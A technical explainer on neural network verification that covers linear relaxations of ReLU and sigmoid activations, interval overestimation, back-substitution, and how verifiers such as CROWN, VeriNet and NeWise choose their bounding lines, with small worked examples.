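# Tightness of convex relaxations for neural network verification on the inputs that really occur

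## How linear bounds turn verification into a solvable problem

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that tries to prove that a trained network satisfies a written specification for every input in a given set, not only for the inputs somebody tested. The set is usually infinite, and most verifiers that scale to realistic networks simplify the problem by enclosing each nonlinear function in the network between straight lines. These lines have to hold on an interval of values. The verifier must compute that interval without knowing exactly which values occur, so the interval is usually too wide, and lines that fit well on it can fit poorly on the values that really occur.

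The leading verifiers use linear bounds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN took first place. This verifier propagates linear bounds through the network and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into smaller cases (branch and bound). Tools of the same family have won every recent edition of the competition, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026).

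### Networks, input regions and robustness

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a vector x, computes Wx + b with a weight matrix W and a bias vector b, and applies an activation function to each entry of the result. A neuron's pre-activation z is the input to its activation function, and a is the output. Common activation functions are the ReLU, max(0, z), and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

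One can formally require that small changes to a picture not change its classification, even though, as Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks*, nobody can easily write down in formulas when a picture shows a dog. For an image x₀ and a number ε, the input region is the set of all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, so every pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others. This set, the ε-ball in the maximum norm, is a box with sides parallel to the axes, and a few linear inequalities per pixel describe it. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) states the verification question as whether the network maps any point of the box to an output where the decision is wrong.

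The network is locally robust at x₀ if it assigns every x in the region the same class c as x₀. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Tale of Two Approximations*, turn this into an optimisation problem. With F_ℓ(x) for the score of class ℓ, they look for the smallest margin in the region:

min over x in the region of [ F_c(x) − max over ℓ ≠ c of F_ℓ(x) ]

If the minimum is positive, the correct class scores higher than every other class on every input in the region, so the network is robust there. If it is zero or negative, a wrong class ties with or beats the correct class on at least one input in the region. A verifier can also minimise F_c − F_ℓ separately for each wrong class ℓ.

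### Why the exact minimum is expensive

Without activation functions, the margin between two classes would be a linear function on a box, and linear programming (minimising a linear function under linear inequalities) could find its minimum in polynomial time. Activation functions make the margin nonlinear. A ReLU has two linear pieces, zero for negative inputs and the identity for positive ones. Fixing which piece applies for every ReLU gives a linear program again, but with n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ ways to do this.

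In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) used this observation to prove that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had claimed NP-completeness for ReLU networks in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange repaired gaps in both halves of that proof. They also showed that the problem is already hard with one hidden layer and a single output. If the number of ReLUs stays below a constant, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from the activation functions and not from the size of the weight matrices. Smooth activation functions have no pieces to enumerate, but *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites an NP-completeness result for a version of the question that allows a small error, which holds for any activation function with bounded slope.

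These are worst cases, but early solvers were also slow in practice. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) noted in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that Reluplex, the exact solver of Katz and colleagues, could take several hours for one input of a network with 300 neurons. Tools have improved greatly since then, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) still describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a challenge.

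### Enclosing an activation function between lines

The verifier can compute a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum instead of the exact minimum. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z always lies in a known interval [l, u]. Linear bounds are two straight lines, one that never runs above the activation function σ on [l, u] and one that never runs below it. The verifier replaces the equation a = σ(z), where a is the neuron's output, with the weaker condition that a lies between the two lines at z. The points (z, a) that satisfy this condition form a convex set containing the graph of σ on [l, u], which is why the method is called a convex relaxation.

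For a ReLU with l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0 there is nothing to relax, since only one linear piece is in play. Otherwise the neuron is unstable. The best upper line is the chord, the straight line through the function's values at the two ends of the interval, here (l, 0) and (u, u):

a ≤ u (z − l) / (u − l)

The two inequalities a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z together match the ReLU exactly from below. With the chord, they form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), a relaxation that Salman and colleagues trace to Ehlers (2017). Its area is |l|·u/2, so it shrinks as either end of the interval moves towards zero. Methods that allow only one lower line use a ≥ αz for some α between 0 and 1, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes α as a parameter that can be optimised.

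Bounding the sigmoid requires both chords and tangents. The sigmoid is convex left of zero and concave right of it. On the interval [0, 2], the chord 0.5 + 0.190z lies below the curve, and any tangent lies above it, such as 0.731 + 0.197(z − 1), the tangent at z = 1. On an interval left of zero, the chord lies above the curve and the tangents lie below it. When the interval straddles zero, the chord may not be a valid bound. On [−2, 2], for example, it is above the curve at z = −1 and below it at z = 1. An upper line then has to start at or above the left end of the curve and touch the curve somewhere on the right. The steepest such line passes through the curve's left endpoint at z = −2 and touches the curve near z = 0.92. Tangents further to the right are also valid and flatter. Several lines are therefore valid for the same neuron, and researchers have proposed different rules for choosing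 one.

With every activation function relaxed in this way, the minimisation contains only linear constraints:

- z = W a + b at every layer, with a taken from the layer before;
- lower line at z ≤ a ≤ upper line at z, for every neuron;
- x in the box.

This is a linear program. Every computation the network can carry out satisfies its constraints, and so do some that the network cannot carry out. The program's minimum is therefore at most the true minimum of the margin.

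### One pass through a small network

The lines at each neuron depend on an interval [l, u], which the verifier has to compute itself, layer by layer. This can be worked through by hand for a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Both are 0 in the original image and ε = 1, so both range over [−1, 1]. The first layer has two ReLU neurons with pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and outputs a₁ and a₂. The second layer has one ReLU neuron with pre-activation z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 1 and output a₃. The correct class scores 2.5 − a₃ and the only other class scores 0, so the margin is 2.5 − a₃.

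The first layer is easy. A pre-activation w·x + b is linear in the input, and over the box it ranges exactly over

[ w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖₁ , w·x₀ + b + ε‖w‖₁ ]

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Corners of the box attain both ends. So z₁ and z₂ each range over [−2, 2], with no overestimation at all.

The way to continue that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which uses only the ends of intervals. Both a₁ and a₂ lie in [0, 2], so z₃ lies in [−1, 3], a₃ lies in [0, 3], and the margin is at least −0.5. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove that the margin is positive. The bound is loose because a₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, while a₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1. Interval arithmetic treats the two as independent and adds maxima that never occur together. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example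 in which this is the only source of error. Two inputs, x in [4, 6] and y in [3, 4], feed two neurons with pre-activations 2x + 3y and x − y. Neither pre-activation is ever negative, so neither ReLU needs relaxing. The output is the first neuron minus the second. Interval arithmetic bounds it by [14, 24], but the output simplifies to x + 4y, whose exact range is [16, 22].

Back-substitution keeps such formulas and carries them through relaxed neurons as well. To bound a quantity from above, the verifier writes it as a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, replaces each activation that has a positive weight by its upper line and each one that has a negative weight by its lower line, and repeats this until only inputs remain. In the small network the upper line of both first-layer neurons is z/2 + 1. Hence

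z₃ ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) − 1 = x₁ + 1 ≤ 2

The variable x₂ cancels, which it could not do in interval arithmetic. From below, the lines a₁ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≥ 0 give z₃ ≥ −1. (The equally valid lines a₁ ≥ z₁ and a₂ ≥ z₂ would have given only −3.) The next interval is thus [−1, 2]. On it the upper line for a₃ is (2/3)(z₃ + 1), and a second round of back-substitution reaches the output:

2.5 − a₃ ≥ 2.5 − (2/3)(a₁ + a₂) ≥ 2.5 − (2/3)(x₁ + 2) ≥ 0.5

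The margin is positive everywhere in the box, so the network is robust there. The last step, which turns a linear function of the inputs into a number, again uses the sum of absolute weights. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that for balls in other norms, Hölder's inequality also gives this number without a further search over the region.

A verifier can solve the full linear program at each neuron. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) describes the same recursion, in which the procedure that bounds the output also bounds the pre-activations of earlier layers. But every neuron needs two bounds, so a network with millions of neurons produces millions of subproblems, as Salman and colleagues observe. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) instead use back-substitution with one line above and one below each activation function. This computes each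 bound with matrix products, which run well on graphics processors. Some tools mix methods. For example, *BaB-prob* (2025) allows either interval arithmetic or linear bounds for the intermediate intervals.

### What a positive and a negative bound mean

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. The procedure above is sound because each step can only enlarge the set of computations considered. If the enlarged set contains no misclassification, the real network has none in the region.

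A robust network can still get a negative bound. If we lower the score of the correct class in the small network from 2.5 − a₃ to 1.5 − a₃, the same pass gives a bound of −0.5 on the margin. Yet a₃ never exceeds 1 in this box, so the true minimum is +0.5 and the network is still robust. The relaxation is loose at points such as x = (1, 0), where it lets both first-layer neurons output 1.5 although each outputs exactly 1. Since a negative bound can come from either a real misclassification or slack between the lines, a verifier that has only the bound must answer "unknown". A method that can leave true properties unproved is called incomplete. Branch and bound restores completeness for ReLU networks by splitting unstable neurons into their two linear cases. The computation this takes can grow exponentially, but tighter lines reduce the number of splits.

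VNN-COMP's scoring rules reflect how much the field values soundness. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none and a wrong answer loses 150. Nearly all such proofs have a limitation, however. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real arithmetic, whereas networks run in finite precision, and that results for cases extremely close to the boundary can change with the software that executes the network.

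### Real, outer and inner intervals

In the small network, the verifier used the interval [−1, 2] for z₃, but z₃ only takes values from −1 to 1. This is because a₁ + a₂ always equals the largest of 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁, and none of these exceeds 2 in the box.

The real interval of a neuron is the smallest interval that contains every pre-activation it takes over the input region, here [−1, 1]. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DualApp*, the preprint of the work by Xue and colleagues, call it the actual domain and define its ends as the minimum and maximum of z over the region. An outer interval is any computed interval guaranteed to contain the real one, such as [−1, 2] from back-substitution or [−1, 3] from interval arithmetic; papers speak of the approximation domain or overestimated domain. An inner interval (underestimated domain) stretches between pre-activations that somebody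 has observed by running the network. The input (0, 0) gives z₃ = −1 and the input (½, ½) gives z₃ = 0, which makes [−1, 0] an inner interval. Everything between two observed values occurs as well, since the network is continuous and the box has no gaps. The three are therefore always nested:

inner interval ⊆ real interval ⊆ outer interval

Without further knowledge, a verifier can safely use only lines that hold on the whole outer interval. Suppose it relaxed the last ReLU on the inner interval [−1, 0] instead. The ReLU is zero on that interval, so the verifier would compute a₃ = 0. If the score of the correct class were 0.5 − a₃, it would report a margin of 0.5 and a proof of robustness, although the input (1, 0) has a₃ = 1 and a margin of −0.5.

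The formula above gives the real interval in the first layer. From the second layer on, verifiers settle for outer intervals, whose excess tends to grow with depth, because the real interval is hard to compute. The pre-activation in these layers is a weighted sum of nonlinear functions of the input, and finding its minimum is a problem of the same form as finding the minimum of the margin. The margin F_c − F_ℓ is itself the pre-activation of a neuron that could be added to the network, with weights equal to the difference between those of the two classes. A method that quickly computed real intervals at every depth would therefore also solve the verification problem. Wu and colleagues accordingly call the real interval at least as difficult to compute as the original problem.

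### Certified radius and verified ratio

Researchers compare relaxations by what they allow a verifier to prove, and work on S-shaped activation functions mostly uses two measures. One is the certified radius of an image, the largest ε for which a verifier proves that the classification does not change. Since the box for a larger ε contains the boxes for all smaller ones, a proof at some ε also covers every smaller value, and a tool can search for the radius by repeating the pass with larger or smaller ε. Papers usually call this radius a "certified lower bound". It bounds the unknown true radius from below, since the network may be robust on a larger box than the verifier can prove. On the same network and image, a larger certified radius therefore indicates a tighter relaxation, not a more robust network.

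The verified ratio is instead the share of test images that the verifier proves robust at a fixed ε. Two relaxations differ visibly only at intermediate ε, because nearly every method proves nearly every correctly classified image robust at a very small ε, and none proves any robust at a large one. An image with a margin bound of −0.001 counts as a failure just like one with a bound of −10, so slightly tighter lines can change the verified ratio a great deal while hardly changing the average certified radius.

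## How an overestimated interval loosens the bounds

A verifier that draws its lines on an outer interval wider than the real one gets looser bounds, because the lines must also cover pre-activations that never occur. Some of this looseness is unavoidable for any sound line. The rest comes from how the verifier picks a line on the interval it was given.

### The loss at one neuron

Suppose a ReLU neuron's real interval is [−1, 1], but the verifier has only established the outer interval [−2, 2]. The chord on the real interval is z/2 + 0.5, which is exact at both ends. The chord on the outer interval is z/2 + 1, which is 0.5 higher everywhere. The relaxation therefore allows outputs up to 1.5 at z = 1, where the neuron outputs 1, and up to 0.5 at z = −1, where it outputs 0. Over the real interval, the area between the chord and the function triples from 0.5 to 1.5.

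A different upper line would not help. Any line that is valid on [−2, 2] must be at least 0 at z = −2 and at least 2 at z = 2, so it is never below z/2 + 1 in between. The lower lines a ≥ αz are valid on every interval, so for a ReLU, the upper bound is the only one that the overestimate must loosen.

For the sigmoid, Wu and colleagues compare the same two intervals and a third, [−1.5, 1.5], and draw the upper line as the tangent at the right end of each. The table gives the height of each upper line at the two ends of the real interval, [−1, 1], and the area between the line and the function over that interval. The ReLU itself is 0 and 1 at these two points, and the sigmoid is 0.269 and 0.731.

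| Outer interval | ReLU line at −1 | ReLU line at 1 | Area (ReLU) | Sigmoid line at −1 | Sigmoid line at 1 | Area (sigmoid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.338 | 0.731 | 0.069 |
| [−1.5, 1.5] | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.445 | 0.743 | 0.188 |
| [−2, 2] | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.566 | 0.776 | 0.342 |

The sigmoid's relaxation loosens more in relative terms, since doubling the interval multiplies its area by about five. Most of the added area is on the left, because the tangent at 2 is much flatter than the tangent at 1 and stays well above the curve as the curve falls.

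Most of this loss is avoidable. On [−2, 2], every tangent that touches the curve at z = 0.92 or further right is valid, and *Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) counts those up to the right end, z = 2, among the upper lines that no other valid line beats at every point. The tangent at z = 1 is one of them, so the wider interval forces no loss at z = 1. At z = −1, the lowest height a valid line can have is 0.323 for [−2, 2] and 0.269 for [−1, 1], a forced loss of 0.054. The rule that always takes the tangent at the end of the outer interval loses 0.228 there. A verifier with a rough estimate of where the real interval ends could choose the better tangent without giving up soundness, and the guided methods described later do this.

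Overestimation can also turn an exact constraint into a relaxed one. Suppose a ReLU has the real interval [0.5, 2], on which a = z holds exactly. With the outer interval [−1, 2], the verifier must treat the neuron as unstable. The upper line becomes (2/3)(z + 1), which allows an output of 1 at z = 0.5. The lower bound a ≥ z would still be exact, but a ≥ 0 allows an output of 0 even at z = 2. The same problem can affect a neuron that is always off. If its real interval is [−2, −0.5] and its outer interval is [−2, 1], the upper line (z + 2)/3 allows an output of 0.5 at z = −0.5, although the neuron always outputs 0. A branch-and-bound verifier may even split on such a neuron, and one of the two cases will contain no input from the region.

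### From one layer to the next

The gap between line and function matters because the next layer adds it up. Let a neuron in the next layer have the pre-activation Σ wⱼaⱼ + b. With h_U for the upper and h_L for the lower line, the upper bound that back-substitution forms from them exceeds the true value at a given input by

Σ over wⱼ > 0 of wⱼ (h_U(zⱼ) − σ(zⱼ)) + Σ over wⱼ < 0 of |wⱼ| (σ(zⱼ) − h_L(zⱼ))

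No term in these sums is negative, so gaps at different neurons cannot cancel. They add up and widen the outer interval in the next layer. The verifier must then draw that layer's lines over the wider interval, which leaves larger gaps. Wu and colleagues call this "dual overestimation effects", because each loose line widens both the output range and the intervals on which later lines must hold.

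For a smooth activation function, the relaxation can loosen proportionally more than the interval widens. The largest gap between the curve and its chord on an interval of width w is at most w²/8 times the largest absolute second derivative on that interval, so an interval that is 10% too wide can increase the gap by about 21%.

Wu and colleagues and Xue and colleagues illustrate the loop with a sigmoid network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs. Both inputs range over [−1, 1]. The following weights reproduce all the real intervals that they report:

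- x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂
- x₅ = 3σ(x₃) + σ(x₄) and x₆ = 2σ(x₃) − σ(x₄)
- y₁ = σ(x₅) − σ(x₆) and y₂ = −2σ(x₅) + σ(x₆)

Here x₃ to x₆ are pre-activations. The first two are linear in the inputs, so their outer interval [−2, 2] is also their real interval. The example uses the tangents at the two ends, which are 0.105z + 0.671 above the curve and 0.105z + 0.329 below it. For x₅, this gives

x₅ ≤ 3(0.105x₃ + 0.671) + (0.105x₄ + 0.671) = 0.42x₁ + 0.21x₂ + 2.683 ≤ 3.313

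(The published value is 3.304, which matches lines rounded to two or three digits.) The true maximum is 3.142, attained at the input (1, 1). There x₃ is 2, where the upper line touches the sigmoid and adds no error. But x₄ is 0, where its upper line has a height of 0.671 instead of the sigmoid's 0.5. This gap accounts for the whole excess of 0.171. The intervals of x₃ and x₄ are exact, so this first round of looseness comes from the lines alone.

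In the second hidden layer the intervals are no longer exact. Because x₅ is always positive, the sigmoid is concave on its interval and the lower line is the chord. At x₅ = 2, the chord is 0.050 below the curve on the real interval and 0.066 below it on the outer interval. The outer interval is about 15% too wide and the gap is 30% larger, which is close to what the square law predicts.

The next table lists all six neurons. The excess is the width of the outer interval minus that of the real interval, divided by the width of the real interval. The last two columns are from a second run on the same network, in which Wu and colleagues used different tangents.

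| Neuron | Real interval | Outer interval, first run | Excess | Outer interval, second run | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | 0% | [−2, 2] | 0% |
| x₄ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | 0% | [−2, 2] | 0% |
| x₅ | [0.857, 3.142] | [0.684, 3.304] | 14.7% | [0.694, 3.292] | 13.7% |
| x₆ | [−0.266, 1.266] | [−0.432, 1.429] | 21.5% | [−0.399, 1.398] | 17.3% |
| y₁ | [0.127, 0.392] | [0.039, 0.495] | 72.1% | [0.033, 0.476] | 67.2% |
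| y₂ | [−1.301, −0.924] | [−1.394, −0.746] | 71.9% | [−1.354, −0.794] | 48.5% |

The accumulated gaps are one cause of the jump from about 20% to 72%. Another is that the real variations in σ(x₅) and σ(x₆) partly cancel in their difference, y₁. Over the input region, σ(x₅) varies by 0.257 and σ(x₆) by 0.346, but y₁ varies by only 0.265 because both tend to rise and fall with x₃. The gaps of the two lines add up, and the percentage compares their sum with the variation left in y₁. An output that is a difference of similar quantities will therefore look badly overestimated, and a classification margin is usually such a difference.

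The verifier still succeeds. The lower end for y₁ is 0.039 and the upper end for y₂ is −0.746, so the first class's score exceeds the second's by at least 0.785 everywhere in the box. With the real intervals, the same comparison would give 1.051. The difference of 0.266 would make verification fail only for a network with a smaller margin.

### A test on 50,000 variants

Xue and colleagues repeated the exercise with 50,000 sets of weights and input intervals for the same architecture, using the line choices of four existing verifiers for S-shaped activation functions. Most of the intervals computed for the two outputs were 50% to 100% too wide, and more than 10% were over 300% too wide. The 72% excess in the single example is therefore fairly typical of this architecture. The networks had only two neurons per layer, so we cannot tell from this test how often much larger excesses arise in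 trained image classifiers.

Xue and colleagues report an excess of over 400% for the hidden neurons x₃, x₄, x₅ and x₆, and around 50% for the outputs. For x₃ and x₄, this cannot be the excess of a properly computed pre-activation interval, because the verifier's ranges for both are exact. The preprint's table gives 0% for these two neurons and less than 22% for x₅ and x₆. The chart of hidden neurons may measure some other quantity, or it may contain an error.

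Taken at face value, these figures would also contradict the idea that excess grows from layer to layer, because they fall sharply at the output. The paper attributes the fall to the network's non-monotonicity and the normalising effect of the activation functions. The second reason is plausible for wide intervals. A sigmoid's output stays between 0 and 1, so widening an interval from [−10, 10] to [−50, 50] hardly changes the output range, provided that the lines also stay between 0 and 1. Relative excess therefore need not increase at every layer.

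An experiment by Lyu and colleagues gives better evidence on depth. They replaced CROWN's fixed choice of lines with an optimised one and measured the average certified radius on sigmoid networks with 20 neurons per layer, trained to diagnose faults in electric drives. The radius grew by 39% with 4 layers, 89% with 8 and 93% with 12. On much larger sigmoid networks for the image collection CIFAR-10, with 2,048 neurons per layer, it grew by 18% with 4 layers, 21% with 6 and 38% with 8. The networks have different true radii, and the experiment did not measure the intervals. Still, we would expect the gain to rise with depth if each poorly chosen line also widens the intervals in later layers.

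### When tighter lines narrow the next interval

Xue and colleagues state the loop between bounding lines and intervals as two theorems. Under the first, if every line in the earlier layers is replaced by one that is pointwise at least as tight, the new outer interval lies inside the original one. Under the second, narrower intervals give tighter lines. Together the theorems suggest that any improvement will carry through the network, though whether it does depends on how the verifier computes its bounds.

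The first theorem holds if the verifier solves the linear program. Tightening a line can only remove points from the feasible set, so the minimum over that set cannot decrease and the maximum cannot increase. This argument works through any number of layers, as long as all the later lines are at least as tight as before.

The published proof instead assumes that the output range of each preceding neuron has shrunk, then applies interval arithmetic to the weighted sum, with separate cases for positive and negative weights. This covers a single layer and ignores how the neurons depend on each other. The theorem is about a linear program that keeps those dependencies, so only the argument about feasible sets supports it.

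Back-substitution needs an additional condition, which Lyu and colleagues call self-consistency. The verifier must use the same lines in the earlier layers no matter which neuron it is bounding. They prove that back-substitution then attains the optimum of the linear program with one upper and one lower line per neuron, so tighter lines never loosen its bounds. Standard CROWN satisfies the condition. Lyu and colleagues observed that tighter lines sometimes gave looser bounds when the condition did not hold.

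The small ReLU network from the previous section can show why. Its third pre-activation z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 1 has the real interval [−1, 1], while back-substitution yields [−1, 2]. Suppose that a slower, exact solver supplies the interval [−1, 1] for this neuron. The chord is then (z₃ + 1)/2. The horizontal line at height 1 is also a valid upper bound, and it lies above the chord everywhere except at the right end. By any pointwise standard the chord is tighter. Yet back-substitution turns it into

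a₃ ≤ (z₃ + 1)/2 = (a₁ + a₂)/2 ≤ (x₁ + 2)/2 ≤ 1.5

whereas the horizontal line simply gives a₃ ≤ 1. If the score of the correct class is 1.5 − a₃ and the other class scores 0, the margin bound is 0 with the tight line and 0.5 with the loose one. Only the loose line proves robustness.

The lines for a₁ and a₂ still allow z₃ = 2. Back-substitution in effect evaluates the chord at that point, which is outside the interval where the chord was supposed to hold. In Salman and colleagues' general formulation of the relaxed problem, the interval determines which lines are valid and also appears as a separate constraint on the pre-activation. The linear program keeps this constraint, here z₃ ≤ 1, and gets a₃ ≤ 1 from the chord. Back-substitution drops it. Under self-consistency, the lines already imply the constraint, so dropping it does not loosen the bound.

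Lyu and colleagues also prove that, even without the condition, lowering the intercept of an upper line or raising that of a lower line never worsens a bound from back-substitution, provided all slopes are held fixed. The slopes determine how the bound depends on the inputs, so these changes affect only its constant term, and they either tighten the bound or leave it unchanged. The two ReLU chords z/2 + 1 and z/2 + 0.5 differ only in their intercepts.

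Two different tangents to the same concave stretch of a curve cross between the points where they touch it, so neither is pointwise tighter. The second run in the table above involves a change of tangents. Wu and colleagues present its lines as tighter, and three of the four inexact intervals shrink at both ends. But the lower end for y₁ falls from 0.039 to 0.033, even though the intervals of x₅ and x₆ both become narrower. So narrower intervals in one layer do not guarantee a narrower interval in the next when the verifier also changes its slopes. This does not contradict the first theorem, because its premise is not met. The second run was still better on balance, with a guaranteed lead of 0.827 for the first class instead of 0.785.

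### When a narrower interval tightens the lines

The second theorem says that if one outer interval lies inside another, then for any pair of lines valid on the wider interval, there is a pair valid on the narrower one that is at least as tight there. In this form the theorem is almost trivial, since the old lines remain valid on the narrower interval. How much tighter the new lines can be is more interesting, and the 2022 preprint and the 2023 paper differ on this.

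The preprint's proof lowers the upper line by δ, the activation function's maximum on the wider interval minus its maximum on the narrower one. The resulting bound can be unsound. For the ReLU, going from [−2, 2] to [−1, 1] gives δ = 2 − 1 = 1, so the chord z/2 + 1 becomes z/2. At z = 1 this line is at 0.5, but the ReLU is 1. For the sigmoid on the same intervals, δ = 0.881 − 0.731 = 0.150, and the tangent at z = 2, once lowered, is at 0.626 when z = 1, below the curve's 0.731. The last step of the proof wrongly assumes that the old upper line lies above the function's maximum at every point of the interval, but a sloping line usually does not. A verifier that moved its lines this way could report proofs of robustness for networks that are not robust.

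Xue and colleagues repair the argument. They move the line down by λ only if it lies at least λ > 0 above the function at every point of the narrower interval, and otherwise they keep the old line. This is sound, but it proves only a weak inequality, and a strict one is sometimes impossible. For example, the tangent at 1 is a valid upper line for the sigmoid on both [−2, 2] and [−1.5, 1.5]. It touches the curve inside the narrower interval, and any other line through that point would cross the curve, so shrinking the interval does not allow a pointwise improvement on this line.

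Even where the repaired shift applies, how much it helps varies. For the ReLU, the chord on [−2, 2] lies at least 0.5 above the function on [−1, 1], and moving it down by 0.5 gives exactly the chord on [−1, 1], the best possible line. For the sigmoid, the tangent at 2 can move down by only 0.045 before it touches the curve at z = 1. Its height at z = −1 is then 0.521, still far above the tangent at 1, which has height 0.338 there. Almost all of the possible tightening comes from changing the slope, which the proof never does.

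The theorem also does not establish whether a given rule finds the better lines. One rule for the lower line of an unstable ReLU chooses between a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z by picking the one with the smaller gap area over the outer interval. The areas are u²/2 and l²/2, so the rule picks a ≥ 0 if |l| > u and a ≥ z if u > |l|. Suppose that in the small ReLU network x₁ ranges over [−1.1, 1] and x₂ over [−1, 1]. Both first-layer intervals are then [−2.1, 2], the rule picks a ≥ 0 twice, and back-substitution gives z₃ ≥ −1, which is exact. If the range of x₁ is reduced to [−0.9, 1], both intervals shrink to [−1.9, 2], and the rule switches to a ≥ z, which gives z₃ ≥ 2x₁ − 1 ≥ −2.8. The second-layer bound is much looser even though the input region is smaller and the first-layer intervals are narrower.

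The bounds are still sound, and the verifier can compute both and keep the tighter one. Intersecting outer intervals from several sources is always valid, and methods that shrink the outer interval often rely on it. But the intersected interval no longer comes from a single set of lines. A verifier that combines it with back-substitution is therefore no longer self-consistent, and it loses the guarantee that tighter lines never make the bounds worse.

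## Rules for choosing the tightest line

Infinitely many straight lines are valid bounds for a sigmoid, even when the interval is known exactly. Verifiers differ in which line they use, and researchers have justified their choices by four different criteria for "tightest".

### Four criteria

Lyu and colleagues use the pointwise criterion, under which one upper line is tighter than another if it is lower at every point of the interval. Two valid lines often cross, however, and then neither counts as tighter. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, compare areas instead. Their verifier, VeriNet, looks for the upper line h_U with the smallest gap area:

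∫ from l to u of (h_U(z) − σ(z)) dz

Gap area can rank any two lines. A pointwise tighter line always has a smaller gap area, but a line with a smaller gap area may not be lower everywhere.

*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) requires that the lines not enlarge the function's output range. The sigmoid is highest at u and lowest at l, so the upper line must satisfy h_U(u) = σ(u) and the lower line h_L(l) = σ(l). Among the lines that meet these conditions, the paper's tool, NeWise, chooses the one with the smallest gap area.

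These three criteria are neuron-wise, because each is applied to one activation function alone. The literature also uses "neuron-wise tightest" for specific lines. Zhang and colleagues mean the lines that preserve the output range, while other papers mean those with the smallest area. The fourth criterion is network-wise. A choice of lines for all neurons is network-wise tightest if no other choice gives a higher lower bound or a lower upper bound on any output of the network over the input region. Such a choice may not exist, because two outputs may need different lines at the same neuron. A verifier can avoid this conflict by choosing lines separately for each bound it computes.

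### Different lines on the same interval

On [−2, 2], the upper line with the smallest gap area passes through the left end of the sigmoid and is tangent to the curve near z = 0.92. The upper line that preserves the output range is the tangent at z = 2.

| | Height at −2 | Height at 0 | Height at 2 | Gap area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | |
| Smallest area: 0.204z + 0.527 | 0.119 | 0.527 | 0.935 | 0.109 |
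| Same output range: 0.105z + 0.671 | 0.461 | 0.671 | 0.881 | 0.683 |

The lines cross near z = 1.45, so neither is tighter under the pointwise criterion. By area, the first line is better by a factor of six.

Zhang and colleagues give a network with one hidden layer in which this better line leads to a worse result. Two inputs range over [−1, 1], and the question is whether the difference between two class scores stays positive. The function

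7σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂)

reproduces their results up to rounding. Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2]. The smallest-area lines give a lower bound of −0.075, which proves nothing, while the output-range lines give 0.164 and prove robustness. (The published values are −0.079 and 0.177.)

The true minimum is 0.334, at the input (−1, −1), where the pre-activations are −2 and 0. The first neuron has a positive weight, so the verifier uses its lower line. At z = −2, the output-range line is exact, but the smallest-area line is 0.055 too low, which lowers the bound by 0.38 after multiplication by the weight of 7. The second neuron has a negative weight, so the verifier uses its upper line. At z = 0, the smallest-area line is 0.027 too high and the output-range line is 0.171 too high. The best choice is therefore the output-range line for the first neuron and the smallest-area line for the second,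 a combination that neither criterion selects on its own. It gives a bound of 0.307, which is also the network-wise optimum that Zhang and colleagues report.

### CROWN, DeepCert, VeriNet and RobustVerifier

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which sorts the neurons of an S-shaped activation function by the signs of l and u:

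- If l ≥ 0, the lower line is the chord, and the upper line is a tangent at some point d in [l, u].
- If u ≤ 0, the upper line is the chord, and the lower line is a tangent.
- If the interval straddles zero, the upper line passes through the left end of the curve and touches the curve at a point d ≥ 0. The lower line passes through the right end and touches the curve at a point d ≤ 0.

In the last case, the upper line touches the curve at the point d that solves σ′(d) = (σ(d) − σ(l))/(d − l), which CROWN finds by binary search. If d is greater than u, the chord is a valid upper line and replaces the tangent. The definition doesn't specify d in the first two cases, but according to Zhang and colleagues' 2022 survey of these rules, CROWN uses the midpoint.

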